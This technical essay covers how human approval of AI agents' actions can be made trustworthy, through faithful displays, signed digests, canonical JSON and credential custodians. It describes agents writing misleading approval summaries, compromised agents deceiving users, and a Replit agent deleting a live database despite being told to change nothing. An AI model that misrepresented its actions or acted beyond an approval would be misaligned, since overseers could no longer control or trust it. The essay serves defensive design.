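| Use a secure viewer that removes active content | The viewer has to understand every format, including secret ones that change with each release |
| Sign a picture of the document | The file is larger and less flexible |

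Alsaid and Mitchell suggest that the signing program request a static version of the document from the application that created it, and sign that version. The signing program then doesn't have to interpret the format, but it still has to find the right application, so they recommend that the signature also cover the file's name, which identifies its type.

Most of these remedies are easier to apply to tool calls. JSON is already static, and a viewer for `pay_invoice` only has to display three fields that the harness's developers defined, whereas a secure viewer for office documents has to handle anything people send. Signing a picture is the exception, because the payment function can't use a picture of the values.

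A tool that runs shell commands accepts a single string, which can call any of thousands of programs, each with its own options. Showing a reviewer the exact string is easy, but the reviewer may have no idea what it does.

### Hardware wallets and trusted rendering

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes how hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, show transactions on their own screens. A protected chip sends the transaction's details directly to the screen, bypassing the computer's ordinary software, which an attacker may have altered. The device decodes the transaction so its owner can check the amount and the recipient before approving.

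In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its signers approved a transaction that their screens displayed incorrectly. A separate device can prevent this only if it decodes the whole transaction into something its owner can judge. The owner learns almost nothing from a long string of digits, even if it is accurate.

The same idea for agents is a trusted rendering, a display that software generates directly from the action and that the agent cannot alter. It helps with accidental errors as well as hostile behavior. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, one participant used Microsoft's Magentic-UI agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. A display built from the cart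 would have shown the mistake.

According to Weng, researchers told vendors that an agent could write a misleading approval request, and the vendors classed this as outside the threats they defend against.

### Weng's four conditions

An approval screen for agents should have a property that Weng calls Consent Integrity, which adapts "what you see is what you sign". This is harder to achieve for an agent than for a wallet, partly because the agent, which may be the attacker, often writes the summary that the person reads. The real action may also be a low-level event, such as starting a program or opening a network connection, which takes much more interpretation than a payment.

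A system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions for every action with significant consequences:

1. **Truthful rendering.** Trusted software computes the display from the action itself and uses nothing from the agent's description.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data is going, whether the action reads passwords, runs downloaded code or gains extra privileges, and whether it deletes something for good or writes outside the project's folder.
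3. **Trusted path.** The agent can't draw on the approval screen, cover it up or answer it.
4. **Binding.** The approval permits the displayed action and no other.

A harness that asks for approval in an ordinary chat window fails the third condition if the agent can also write in that window. The fourth condition ties each approval to one exact action. The agent may still explain itself, but the screen must label the explanation as untrusted.

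The second condition is an ideal, since no analyzer can work out the effects of every program. Weng defines a weaker version that depends on how good the analyzer is. The display includes every security fact the analyzer can reliably extract, and it marks as uninspectable or high-risk anything the analyzer can't classify. The goal is that whenever a dangerous action runs after an approval, the approval named the danger or warned that the analyzer couldn't inspect the action.

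Labeling a command "uninspectable" is more honest than promising to explain every command, because the reviewer at least knows that nobody has checked it. But the label is useful only if it is rare, and it was not rare in Weng's tests.

### One list of trusted tools

Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines of Python for shell commands. It removes padding from a command, decodes any encoded parts and checks the result for anything dangerous. If the command runs a script, the prototype reads the script as well. It keeps track of which files the agent wrote, built or downloaded, so that a harmless script doesn't need a new approval each time it runs. When it finds a danger or can't classify the command, it sends the command to a person for approval. Otherwise, the command runs without a prompt.

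The prototype did well on test cases that Weng had written, but so had an earlier version that let common misuses through. Weng therefore ran the prototype on commands from two collections by other people. A public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs provided 1,330 commands, and tldr-pages, a community collection of normal usage examples, provided 28,798.

| Result | Misuse catalogue | Ordinary commands |
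|---|---|---|
| Ran with no prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted because of a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

The prototype silently passed 10.0% of misuses and couldn't inspect 87.0% of ordinary commands. Both figures depend on a single list of trusted tools, because the analyzer clears a command only if it uses a tool on the list. For 83.4% of the ordinary commands, the only reason for the uninspectable label was that the tool wasn't on the list. People can also misuse trusted tools, and every misuse that passed silently used one.

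Adding a tool to the list removes prompts for its normal uses and may let some of its misuses through unreviewed. Removing it does the opposite. With an empty list, the reviewer would have to approve or reject almost every command.

The prototype marked ordinary commands uninspectable more often than misuses, so the label is a poor indicator of danger. It also let a larger share of the misuses than of the ordinary commands through without a prompt. This is probably because the misuse catalogue covers 478 programs, many of them standard, while the ordinary examples cover 6,503, most of which are not on any list.

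That also makes 87.0% a poor estimate of what a particular user would see. The collection gives rare tools about as much space as common ones, whereas a programmer's agent may use the same few tools all day. A company could list those tools and get far fewer prompts. Weng also cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by extending the analyzer to detect more kinds of file writing and password reading, but doubts that a program can avoid the trade-off if it only inspects commands from outside before they run.

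The invoice agent mostly avoids the problem because `pay_invoice` does one thing. Its developers can write a fixed template with a place for each of the three fields, and have the harness refuse any call with a field that the template doesn't show. An agent with ten such tools needs ten templates, which is manageable. This is a good reason to give an agent narrow tools instead of a general shell wherever the job allows.

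### What the prototype left out

Weng built and tested the parts that analyze a command, display it and refuse to run a different command under the same approval. The paper specifies two other parts but assumes they are already in place. One is a sandbox that forces every significant action through the checking software. Without it, the agent could bypass the analyzer. The other is the trusted path, a screen and a way for the reviewer to respond that the agent can't reach.

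These are large omissions, because the display is trustworthy only if both parts work. The test results measure how well the analyzer classifies commands, not how safe a whole product would be. Weng didn't run the prototype with any commercial agent. The analyzer takes about a twentieth of a millisecond per command, which is encouraging, but the missing parts would probably take much longer.

### Text that looks like something else

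A reviewer can see an exact copy of a command and still misread it because of the characters in it. Some characters are invisible. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and mixing them with English can change the order in which parts of a line appear. Letters from different alphabets can also look identical, so two supplier names that look the same may be different strings.

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's writing systems, published guidance on this for source code in its technical standard UTS #55. The standard covers how editors and review tools should display the parts of a program in their proper order, how they should make invisible characters visible, and when they should warn about look-alike names. Approval screens need the same protections because they show commands and names that an outsider may have influenced. For invoice 4711,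 the harness could also compare the supplier's name with the company's list of suppliers and alert the reviewer if there is no exact match.

### Faithful displays and human understanding

Weng's paper guarantees at most that the display is faithful, not that anyone understands it. Automated reviewers seem to make good use of such displays. In Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), *Approve What, Exactly?*, 15 language models acting as reviewers refused 30% of harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown a display made from the call. With that display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test items.

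There appears to be no comparable experiment with people. Several studies from 2026 had people judge an agent's actions, but none compared a false description by the agent with a faithful display of the same action. The studies show how people behave when they are given accurate information, and the results are not reassuring.

In the closest study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The first screen gave a short description, and the second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third, arranged around a statement of what the action would lead to.

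| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequences stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding the exact arguments, the step most like a trusted rendering, reduced harmful approvals by about 12 percentage points, but people still approved more than two in five harmful actions. One scenario shows why. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The screen shows the correct file and an approved recipient, but not that the file contains the individual invoice rows.

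Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequences may be due to chance, because the uncertainty range for the estimated 7.9-point difference includes zero. Neither of the two fullest screens outperformed the other when the harm depended on several earlier steps. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than an accountant approving routine payments.

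An accurate command can also be too short to be useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of the 290 user reports it examined. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

### When people understand the request and approve it anyway

Reviewers can approve actions they should reject even when the requests are in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Each approval request was in ordinary words and gave the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to review every action still approved those seven 40.3%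 of the time.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Nobody's real messages were at risk, which probably made people more willing to approve.

Hidden deception is harder still to notice. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a security notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 20.0% with a reminder that stayed on screen and 25.0% with alerts that interrupted the work. The participants used the agent's results rather than approving single actions, so these percentages don't apply directly to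 approval screens.

The alerts worked much better when checking was easy. With search results, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50%, but with travel plans it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An approval screen should therefore show the evidence next to the warning, such as the amount on the original invoice beside the amount in the call. Warnings can also backfire. Some participants who missed the deception said the alerts had made them trust the system more.

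Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a display works. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record their agent gives its users and tested the new version on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents were about equally confident on every task, though they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. Many ran tests and inspected the results without producing the evidence that would have exposed the problem.

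### Fatigue and habituation

Habituation is the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps happening. A person who has approved 200 correct payments may click yes on the next one before reading it. There seem to be no long-term studies of people approving agents' actions, so the evidence comes from surveys and related work.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review, by their own account. Even among those who said they closely review most of an agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. These are self-reports, and the survey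 can't show whether the developers used to be more careful.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents may have improved during those seven months, which would make some of the extra approvals reasonable, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

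If habituation works the same way for approval prompts, reviewers may stop reading even a faithful display if it appears too often. Weng's prototype would have interrupted the reviewer for 95.9% of the ordinary commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The reviewer who receives five hundred is much more likely to stop reading, though most people would call that guard safer. Choosing the right five is also difficult. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

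In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt users constantly or to leave decisions to an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers either. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw, though most of them had chosen "ask me" for nearly everything.

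A company can test whether its reviewers are still reading the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes habituation testing, in which reviewers occasionally receive a harmless proposal with a significant error, and the system blocks the action whatever they answer. For the invoice agent, this could be a payment of 2,500.00 against an invoice for 250.00. The paper also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. If someone approves the test payment in two seconds, the company learns, without losing any money, that its approval step isn't working.

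## Tying an approval to one exact action

A reviewer who approves an action after reading an accurate display still depends on the harness to run that action. The approval itself often contains very little information. In LangChain's hotel example, it was the single word "accept", which the framework matched to a paused run by an identifier. If someone changed the pending call during the pause, the same approval would apply to the new call.

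*ADR-132*, a design note for AI tools in the website-management system TYPO3, describes a flaw that developers fixed in August 2026. People could approve an agent's pending tool calls on two screens. One screen sent back a fingerprint of the calls along with the answer. The other sent only the run's identifier and the yes or no, so a person could approve calls that the screen had never displayed. The first screen had a gap too, because the server compared fingerprints before it gained exclusive access to the stored run, and the calls could change in between. The developers moved the fingerprint calculation into one shared component, and the server now refuses any answer whose fingerprint is missing or wrong.

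### Digests and signatures

The fingerprint is a digest, the output of a hash function. A hash function turns any sequence of bytes, however long, into a number of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the number has 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing one character gives a digest that looks unrelated. Some inputs must share a digest, since there are more possible inputs than digests, but cryptographers designed SHA-256 to be collision resistant, meaning that nobody could feasibly find two such inputs.

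For invoice 4711, the harness would compute the call's digest when it displays the call, and the reviewer's answer would include that digest. Just before paying, the harness would recompute the digest from the stored call and stop if the two digests differed.

Checking the call against a stored digest catches accidents and stale screens, but it doesn't stop an intruder who can write to the harness's database. The intruder can change the payee and replace the stored digest with one computed from the altered call. A digital signature prevents this. The reviewer's device signs the digest with a secret key, and the harness checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The intruder can still alter the call but can't sign the altered version. The secret key must be kept where the agent can't use it.

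A signature protects only the bytes it covers. In *Digital signatures have a big problem with meaning*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, Wheeler and Wheeler (2005) recall a 1990s plan for card payments. Customers would attach a certificate marked "non-repudiation" to each payment, which would shift the burden of proof in a dispute from the merchant to the customer. The customer's signature covered the transaction but not the certificate, so a merchant might have been able to replace an unmarked certificate with a marked one. An approval that covers an amount but not its currency has the same weakness.

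### A canonical form for JSON

A digest depends on bytes, and the same tool call can have many spellings. These two texts describe the same payment but have different digests:

```json
{"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice": "4711",
 "supplier": "Northgate Paper", "amount": 250.00}}
```

```json
{ "arguments": { "amount": 2.5e2, "supplier": "Northgate Paper",
                 "invoice": "4711" },
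  "name": "pay_invoice" }
```

RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme of 2020, defines a canonical form, a single agreed encoding for each piece of data. A program sorts the names in every object, removes all whitespace outside strings, and writes each number as JavaScript would, with the fewest digits that identify the same double-precision value. Lists keep their order, because the order may matter. Both texts above become:

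```json
{"arguments":{"amount":250,"invoice":"4711","supplier":"Northgate Paper"},"name":"pay_invoice"}
```

They now have the same bytes and therefore the same digest. If someone changes the amount to 2500, the canonical text gains a character and its digest changes completely.

The canonicalization scheme accepts only I-JSON, a stricter form of JSON that forbids repeated names. A call that gives the amount twice therefore has no canonical form, but the parser still has to catch the repeated name. Large numbers are more dangerous because different values can round to the same double-precision number, as the payment references 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 do. Unless the agent wrote the references as strings, two payments that differed only in these references would have the same canonical form and digest, and an approval for one would also be valid for the other.

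Approval systems differ on whether to allow fractions. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, allows them and specifies the shortest decimal form that preserves the value. The code library sudp rejects them. According to a comment in its code, they have "no byte-reproducible canonical form across endpoints". That is too strong, since RFC 8785 defines one, but the caution is sensible because every programming language involved has to implement the rule perfectly. sudp would reject invoice 4711 if its amount were written as `250.00`, so the agent would have to send 25000 cents or the string `"250.00"`.

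Accented letters cause similar trouble. Unicode can represent é as one character or as an e followed by an accent. Nelson requires programs to convert all strings to one of these forms before computing a digest. RFC 8785 leaves strings unchanged, yet Nelson recommends it as a compatible reference. A developer who uses an ordinary RFC 8785 library and skips the conversion could get a different digest when a supplier has an accent in its name, and the harness would refuse a legitimate payment.

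### Gutmann's argument for copying the bytes

Some security engineers think canonicalization is a mistake. In *Why XML Security is Broken*, Peter Gutmann (2004), who wrote the security library cryptlib, criticized the practice in XML, where programs sign a canonical form of a document. He argued that XML has too many variable parts for any set of rules to handle, including line endings, character encodings, namespaces and style sheets. He wrote that the designers of X.509 certificates had spent about ten years on much simpler rules before giving up, while the email security systems PGP and S/MIME needed only one rule: "Grab the input blob and sign it as is".

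A year later, in the same thread as the Wheelers, Gutmann (2005) extended the complaint to ASN.1, an older data format that does have strict encoding rules. He wrote that so many programs got these rules wrong that the only safe method was "an exact bit-for-bit copy from A to B". An agent harness that followed this advice would keep the text the reviewer approved, sign those bytes and execute from them without rewriting them.

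Rich Salz, who worked for DataPower, a maker of XML security equipment, had already explained why people canonicalize in a 2002 message, *XML canonization*. A recipient may parse a document and later rebuild its text with the same meaning but the attributes in another order, and a signature over the original bytes would then fail. Salz wrote that a sender who is confident that nobody will modify the bytes can skip canonicalization, but he didn't recommend it. When Gutmann's essay came up in 2005, Salz accepted only the complaint that signing XML requires a program to process XML, and dismissed the rest as "just blowing smoke".

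Both men had a professional stake in the question. Salz's company sold the technology, and Gutmann had repeatedly tried and failed to add it to his own library. Gutmann's essay contains an example that supports Salz's side. Mail programs sometimes strip spaces from the ends of lines, which breaks any signature sent separately from the message. Gutmann proposed sending the message and signature in one package that nothing would alter in transit.

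Gutmann wanted XML's designers to give up canonicalization and use existing signing tools, but they kept it and revised it. *Canonical XML Version 2.0* (Boyer, Marcy and colleagues, 2011) lists "minimizing attack surface" and "determining what is signed" among the reasons for the revision.

JSON is a much easier case. It has no namespaces or style sheets, and Nelson's canonicalization rules fit in six short items. But the draft still contains an ambiguity of the kind Gutmann warned about. Each receipt's identifier is the digest of the receipt's canonical text. One passage excludes the identifier and the signature from that text, while another excludes only the signature and a different field. Two careful developers could follow different passages and compute different identifiers for the same receipt.

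### Canonicalize once, then copy

Signing the model's original text has a drawback that didn't arise in Gutmann's email examples, because several programs need to work with the contents of a tool call. The display needs separate fields, and a log is much more useful if an auditor can search it. Different programs may also need to recognize the same action without exchanging the original text. In IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another draft, two policy engines evaluate an action independently and each record the digest of its canonical form, so an auditor can match the two records. AegisAgent's *ADR-0003* (2026) describes an approval system in which four programs, written in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust, must compute identical digests for the same action. Each would otherwise write JSON in its own way.

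Four implementations also mean four chances to get a rule wrong, which was Gutmann's point. A harness can reduce this risk by canonicalizing only once. It parses the model's text with a strict parser, writes the resulting object in canonical form, and treats those bytes as the action from then on. The display comes from those bytes, the reviewer's device signs their digest, and the payment service receives the same bytes. Anyone who checks the signature later can hash the bytes as they are.

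Nelson's receipts work nearly this way. Each one carries the exact bytes that the user signed, and a program may use them directly once it has verified the signature. But the receipt also repeats the same information in readable fields. If a program verifies the signed bytes and then acts on the readable fields, it executes a copy that the signature check didn't cover. It should read the action from the bytes it verified.

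### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

Binding an approval to an action achieves little if the agent can act without an approval. An invoice agent that holds the company's bank credentials could contact the bank directly and never call `pay_invoice`. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an agent on the programming service Replit that erased a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent had working credentials for the live system, and the instructions could not block it from using them.

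*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol to deal with both problems. The agent never receives the credential. A separate program, the custodian, keeps it encrypted and uses it only for an operation that the user has signed. The record of an operation has three parts, which might look like this for invoice 4711.

| Part | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
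| What may happen | Type, target, scope | Use the bank credential to pay 250.00 to Northgate Paper for invoice 4711 |
| Who may act | Redeemer, recipient | The custodian; no recipient, because no secret leaves storage |
| For how long and how often | Expiry, multiplicity | Until 5 p.m. on Monday; once |

The payment then goes through six steps.

1. The agent makes its usual call, with a reference in place of the bank credential. Software outside the agent turns the call into an operation, `o`, in canonical form.
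2. The custodian creates a random number called a freshness token, `r`, which expires within minutes. It sends `o` and `r` to the user's device.
3. The device displays the operation. If the user approves, the device computes a digest of the operation and the token together, and an authenticator such as a passkey signs the result. The same use of the passkey produces a key that can unlock the stored credential.
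4. The device sends the operation, the token, the signature and the unlocking key to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
5. The custodian crosses the token off its list before it checks anything else, so even a failed attempt uses the token up. It checks the expiry time, recomputes the digest from the operation it received and verifies the signature.
6. The custodian unlocks the credential, makes the payment itself and gives the agent only the result.

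The value that the passkey signs in the third step is:

```
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
```

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and the label is a fixed string that keeps signatures made for other purposes from counting as approvals. If anyone changes the amount after the user signs, H(o) changes, so β changes and the signature no longer matches. If anyone submits the same approval again, the custodian finds the token gone.

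The token is short-lived, so one issued on Friday evening would expire long before Monday. If an agent waits over the weekend for approval, the harness would have to request the token when the reviewer opens the approval request.

The protocol added only 0.76 milliseconds to a call in the team's test, but the test used a software stand-in for the passkey and didn't count the time a person takes to decide.

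### What the SUDP team proved

Yu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the agent and most of the network has only a negligible probability of making the custodian accept an operation the user didn't sign. The proof is a reduction, which shows that any successful attack would also break one of the underlying cryptographic tools.

Suppose the custodian accepts a payment that the user never approved. It must have verified a signature on some value β. If the user's passkey never signed that β, the attacker has forged a signature. If the passkey did sign it, it did so for a different operation or token, so two different inputs have led to the same digest and the attacker has found a collision. An attacker could also get lucky if the custodian happened to draw the same random token twice. Adding up these possibilities gives the bound:

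```
chance of success ≤ N·ε_sig + ε_cr + q²/2^λ
```

N is the number of passkeys and other credentials the user has registered, ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature for one of them, and ε_cr is the chance of finding a collision. The last term accounts for the chance that a token repeats, where q is the number of requests and λ is the length of a token in bits. With 128-bit tokens and a billion requests, this term is about 3 in 10²¹.

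The team proved a similar result about secrecy. The agent sees nothing it could use to recover the credential, apart from what the payment's result reveals. A thief who copies the custodian's encrypted storage can't read it, but one who can read the custodian's memory during a payment gets the credential. Preventing that requires special hardware.

Yu and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that both ends of the protocol behave correctly. Their assumptions are that the operation includes every field that affects what the payment does, that the user's device displays all of those fields, that the custodian's action depends only on the approved operation and the stored secret, and that two different operations never have the same canonical bytes. The paper gives good reasons why each condition is necessary and some advice on meeting them, but a developer has to satisfy them for each tool.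 If the developer of `pay_invoice` leaves the currency out of the operation, the company may pay in the wrong currency even though the theorem still holds.

The user in the proof also approves every request. This is a reasonable way to model an attacker who can ask for anything, and it means the theorem doesn't depend on or describe the user's judgment.

### Payment codes and mandates

Yu and colleagues count an EU regulation on online payments among the closest precedents for their protocol. Since September 2019, it has required "dynamic linking", which means that the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both. If either one changes, the code stops working. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

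The rule links the code only to the amount and the payee, so the code would stay valid if the invoice number changed. That is reasonable for a bank, which mainly needs those two facts. SUDP is broader because it has to cover operations other than payments. Yu and colleagues also point out that the banking procedures assume a person dealing directly with a trusted app. When an agent starts the payment, somebody has to build an equally trustworthy screen outside the agent.

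Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates to authorize purchases by agents. When the user is present, they sign a cart mandate that fixes the items and the price, so they approve one specific purchase. When the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. The agent can then choose any purchase that meets those conditions, and nobody reviews its choice before it pays.

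### Whether equivalent actions can share one form

SUDP and RFC 8785 remove differences in spelling. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for a checkpoint between agents and their tools, is meant to go further and give all "semantically equivalent" proposals the same canonical form, whichever agent framework produced them. The harness then binds each approval to the digest of that form, and a tool runs only if it receives a signed approval for that digest.

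Fatmi's example has three requests to send the same short email. The second lists its fields in a different order from the first. The third adds a space after the message and an empty field. All three have the same canonical form and the same digest.

Canonicalizing with RFC 8785 could make the first two requests match, but matching the third requires deciding that the space and the empty field don't matter. That is probably true of an email, but it could be false for a tool that writes a file or sets a password, where a space at the end is part of the data. The tool must also send the canonical version of the message. If it sent the agent's original text, the approval would not cover the parts that canonicalization had removed.

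Boyer (2001) described this limit in *Canonical XML*, warning that two documents with different canonical forms may still be equivalent in a particular application, under rules "for which no generalized XML specification could account". Someone who knows the application has to write those rules.

This is quite feasible for `pay_invoice`. Its developer could express amounts in cents and replace each supplier's name with the supplier's number in the company's records. "Northgate Paper" and "NORTHGATE PAPER" would then give the same digest. A tool that reads one calendar or sends a message to a known contact could have similar rules.

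No algorithm can decide for every pair of shell commands whether they do the same thing, for the same reason that none can decide for every program whether it finishes. Fatmi excludes "semantic interpretation" from the system's scope because it would make decisions less predictable. But concluding that an extra space is meaningless requires some interpretation, and this is the weakest part of the design.

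A harness doesn't need to recognize every equivalence. If it gives equivalent actions different digests, the reviewer sees an unnecessary prompt. Giving different actions the same digest is much worse, because an approval for one can then run the other. A developer who is unsure whether two actions are equivalent should therefore always treat them as different. SUDP's proof requires only that different actions are never treated as the same and that the encoding is consistent.

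Faramesh also uses the digest to stop duplicates. In a test with a million copies of one request, spread over 64 parallel workers, the action never ran twice. This helps prevent a double payment when an agent crashes and retries. But a company that pays the same rent every month may issue identical calls on purpose, and Faramesh could treat February's payment as a repeat of January's. A developer could avoid this by adding the month to the call. SUDP allows identical operations because each approval gets a new token.

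Another part of the Faramesh tests is hard to interpret. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, but Fatmi also reports a coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, where 1 would mean that nothing ran without a valid approval. By the paper's formula, that is about seven unapproved executions in every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but a checkpoint that is supposed to refuse when anything goes wrong should have refused those too.

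### Approvals that cover more than one action

Many products let a reviewer approve more than one action at a time. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, lists three possible responses to a tool call, which are to approve it, deny it, or approve it for the session. Session approval reduces the number of prompts, which tired reviewers will welcome, but approving invoice 4711 could then also approve invoice 4712, whose amount the reviewer has never seen.

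AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers who offer lasting approvals to limit each one to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments, and not to offer them for high-risk operations. AWS says that approving every future use of a tool, whatever the arguments, effectively removes human oversight from that class of actions.

Nelson's delegation receipts are signed, limited approvals. Before the agent starts, the user signs a list of permitted and forbidden operations, a time window and a digest of the operator's instructions to the agent. If the operator later changes those instructions, the digest no longer matches. A receipt can also include a digest of all the agent's tool descriptions, which reveals whether what a tool accepts has changed since the user signed.

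The basic list in a receipt names only an operation and a resource, so it could permit payments to Northgate without limiting their size. For an action outside the list, the user can sign a small additional receipt that covers only that action. Another draft, the IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), makes approval of one exact action the normal case and leaves the signing key with the approver.

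SUDP's multiplicity field can also permit unlimited use of an approval until it expires, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk routines such as reading an inbox. The published library doesn't implement this yet and rejects such approvals. That matters little for an invoice agent, because payments are infrequent enough to sign one by one. A company with too many payments for that could have its reviewer approve a list of exact payments with one signature, which SUDP's design allows as long as the device displays every item.

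### Valid signatures on bad payments

A signature over a digest shows that somebody used a particular key on particular bytes. Wheeler and Wheeler object to equating this with a handwritten signature, which implies that a person has read, understood and agreed to something. A reviewer who has stopped reading can still approve with a passkey, because it requires only a touch or a glance.

Binding also does not make the display true. If a faulty template shows 250.00 for a call that contains 2,500.00, the reviewer's device will sign the digest of the larger payment and every later check will succeed. This is why Weng lists binding as one of four conditions for Consent Integrity, alongside a truthful and complete display. In the agent software Bernstein, the digest of the approval card also covers the context that the approver received. This would not prevent a bad payment, but an investigator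 could use it to establish what the approver had been told.

The signed approval doesn't show whether the payment went through. The bank might have rejected it, or the connection might have failed before the bank replied. A draft at the IETF calls for separate records of whether an action was permitted and what the agent actually did.

The reviewer can also approve a bad action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if the display is correct and the user approves it. If Northgate's invoice charges for paper that never arrived, the reviewer may approve an accurate request, and the protocol will ensure that exactly 250.00 goes to Northgate. The money will go to whichever bank account the supplier file lists at that moment, unless the developer included the account number in the operation.

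## Effects that the approved text does not settle

The supplier's bank account isn't the only thing an approved call can leave open. This can happen in three ways:

1. It can name something stored elsewhere. The command `sh monthly_report.sh` runs whatever that file contains, and a reviewer who has seen only the command hasn't seen the script.
2. The world can change between approval and execution. A reviewer approves an order for printer paper at 40.00, and the shop raises its price before the agent places the order.
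3. An argument can itself be a program. A tool that runs Python might receive `print(sum(amounts))`, which adds up a list of invoice amounts. All the code is on the screen, but the reviewer has to work out what it does.

### Names for things stored elsewhere

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each describes a flaw, since fixed by the vendor, that let the product do something an approval didn't cover. In five cases, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw let a user approve a command that ran a script, and the approval stayed valid after someone rewrote the script. The other 12 flaws didn't depend on a later change. For example, Claude Code could load the newest version of a plugin from a branch with the same name as the pinned version the user had approved.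 Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they give little idea of how common such flaws are in other products.

A harness can close this gap by putting a digest of the script in the approved call and checking the script against it before running. It should then run the copy it checked, because reopening the file by name may return a different file. The reviewer also has to see the script, since the digest doesn't show what the script does.

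One digest is rarely enough, because a script may use other scripts and installed packages, and even a command's name only refers to a program. In one OpenClaw case, the approved command started a different program because the list of folders that the computer searches for programs had changed.

However, every legitimate update cancels the approval. That is acceptable for a monthly report script that changes twice a year, but an agent that rewrites its own script every few minutes would need a new approval each time. The fix is easy for a payment, because the developer can copy the supplier's account number into the call and show it to the reviewer.

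### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call the second problem a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for places where this flaw could occur in 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. In 56 of them, a later step assumed that something read in an earlier step was still true, which makes the flaw possible but doesn't show that it occurred. There is little research on the subject. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review published in July, lists only two papers on it.

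The other paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is about agents that use web browsers. A page can change during the seconds a model takes to choose its next click. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement can load late and cover the spot the agent was about to click. The researchers tested ten open-source agents, and every one acted on outdated information in some of the 14 test cases.

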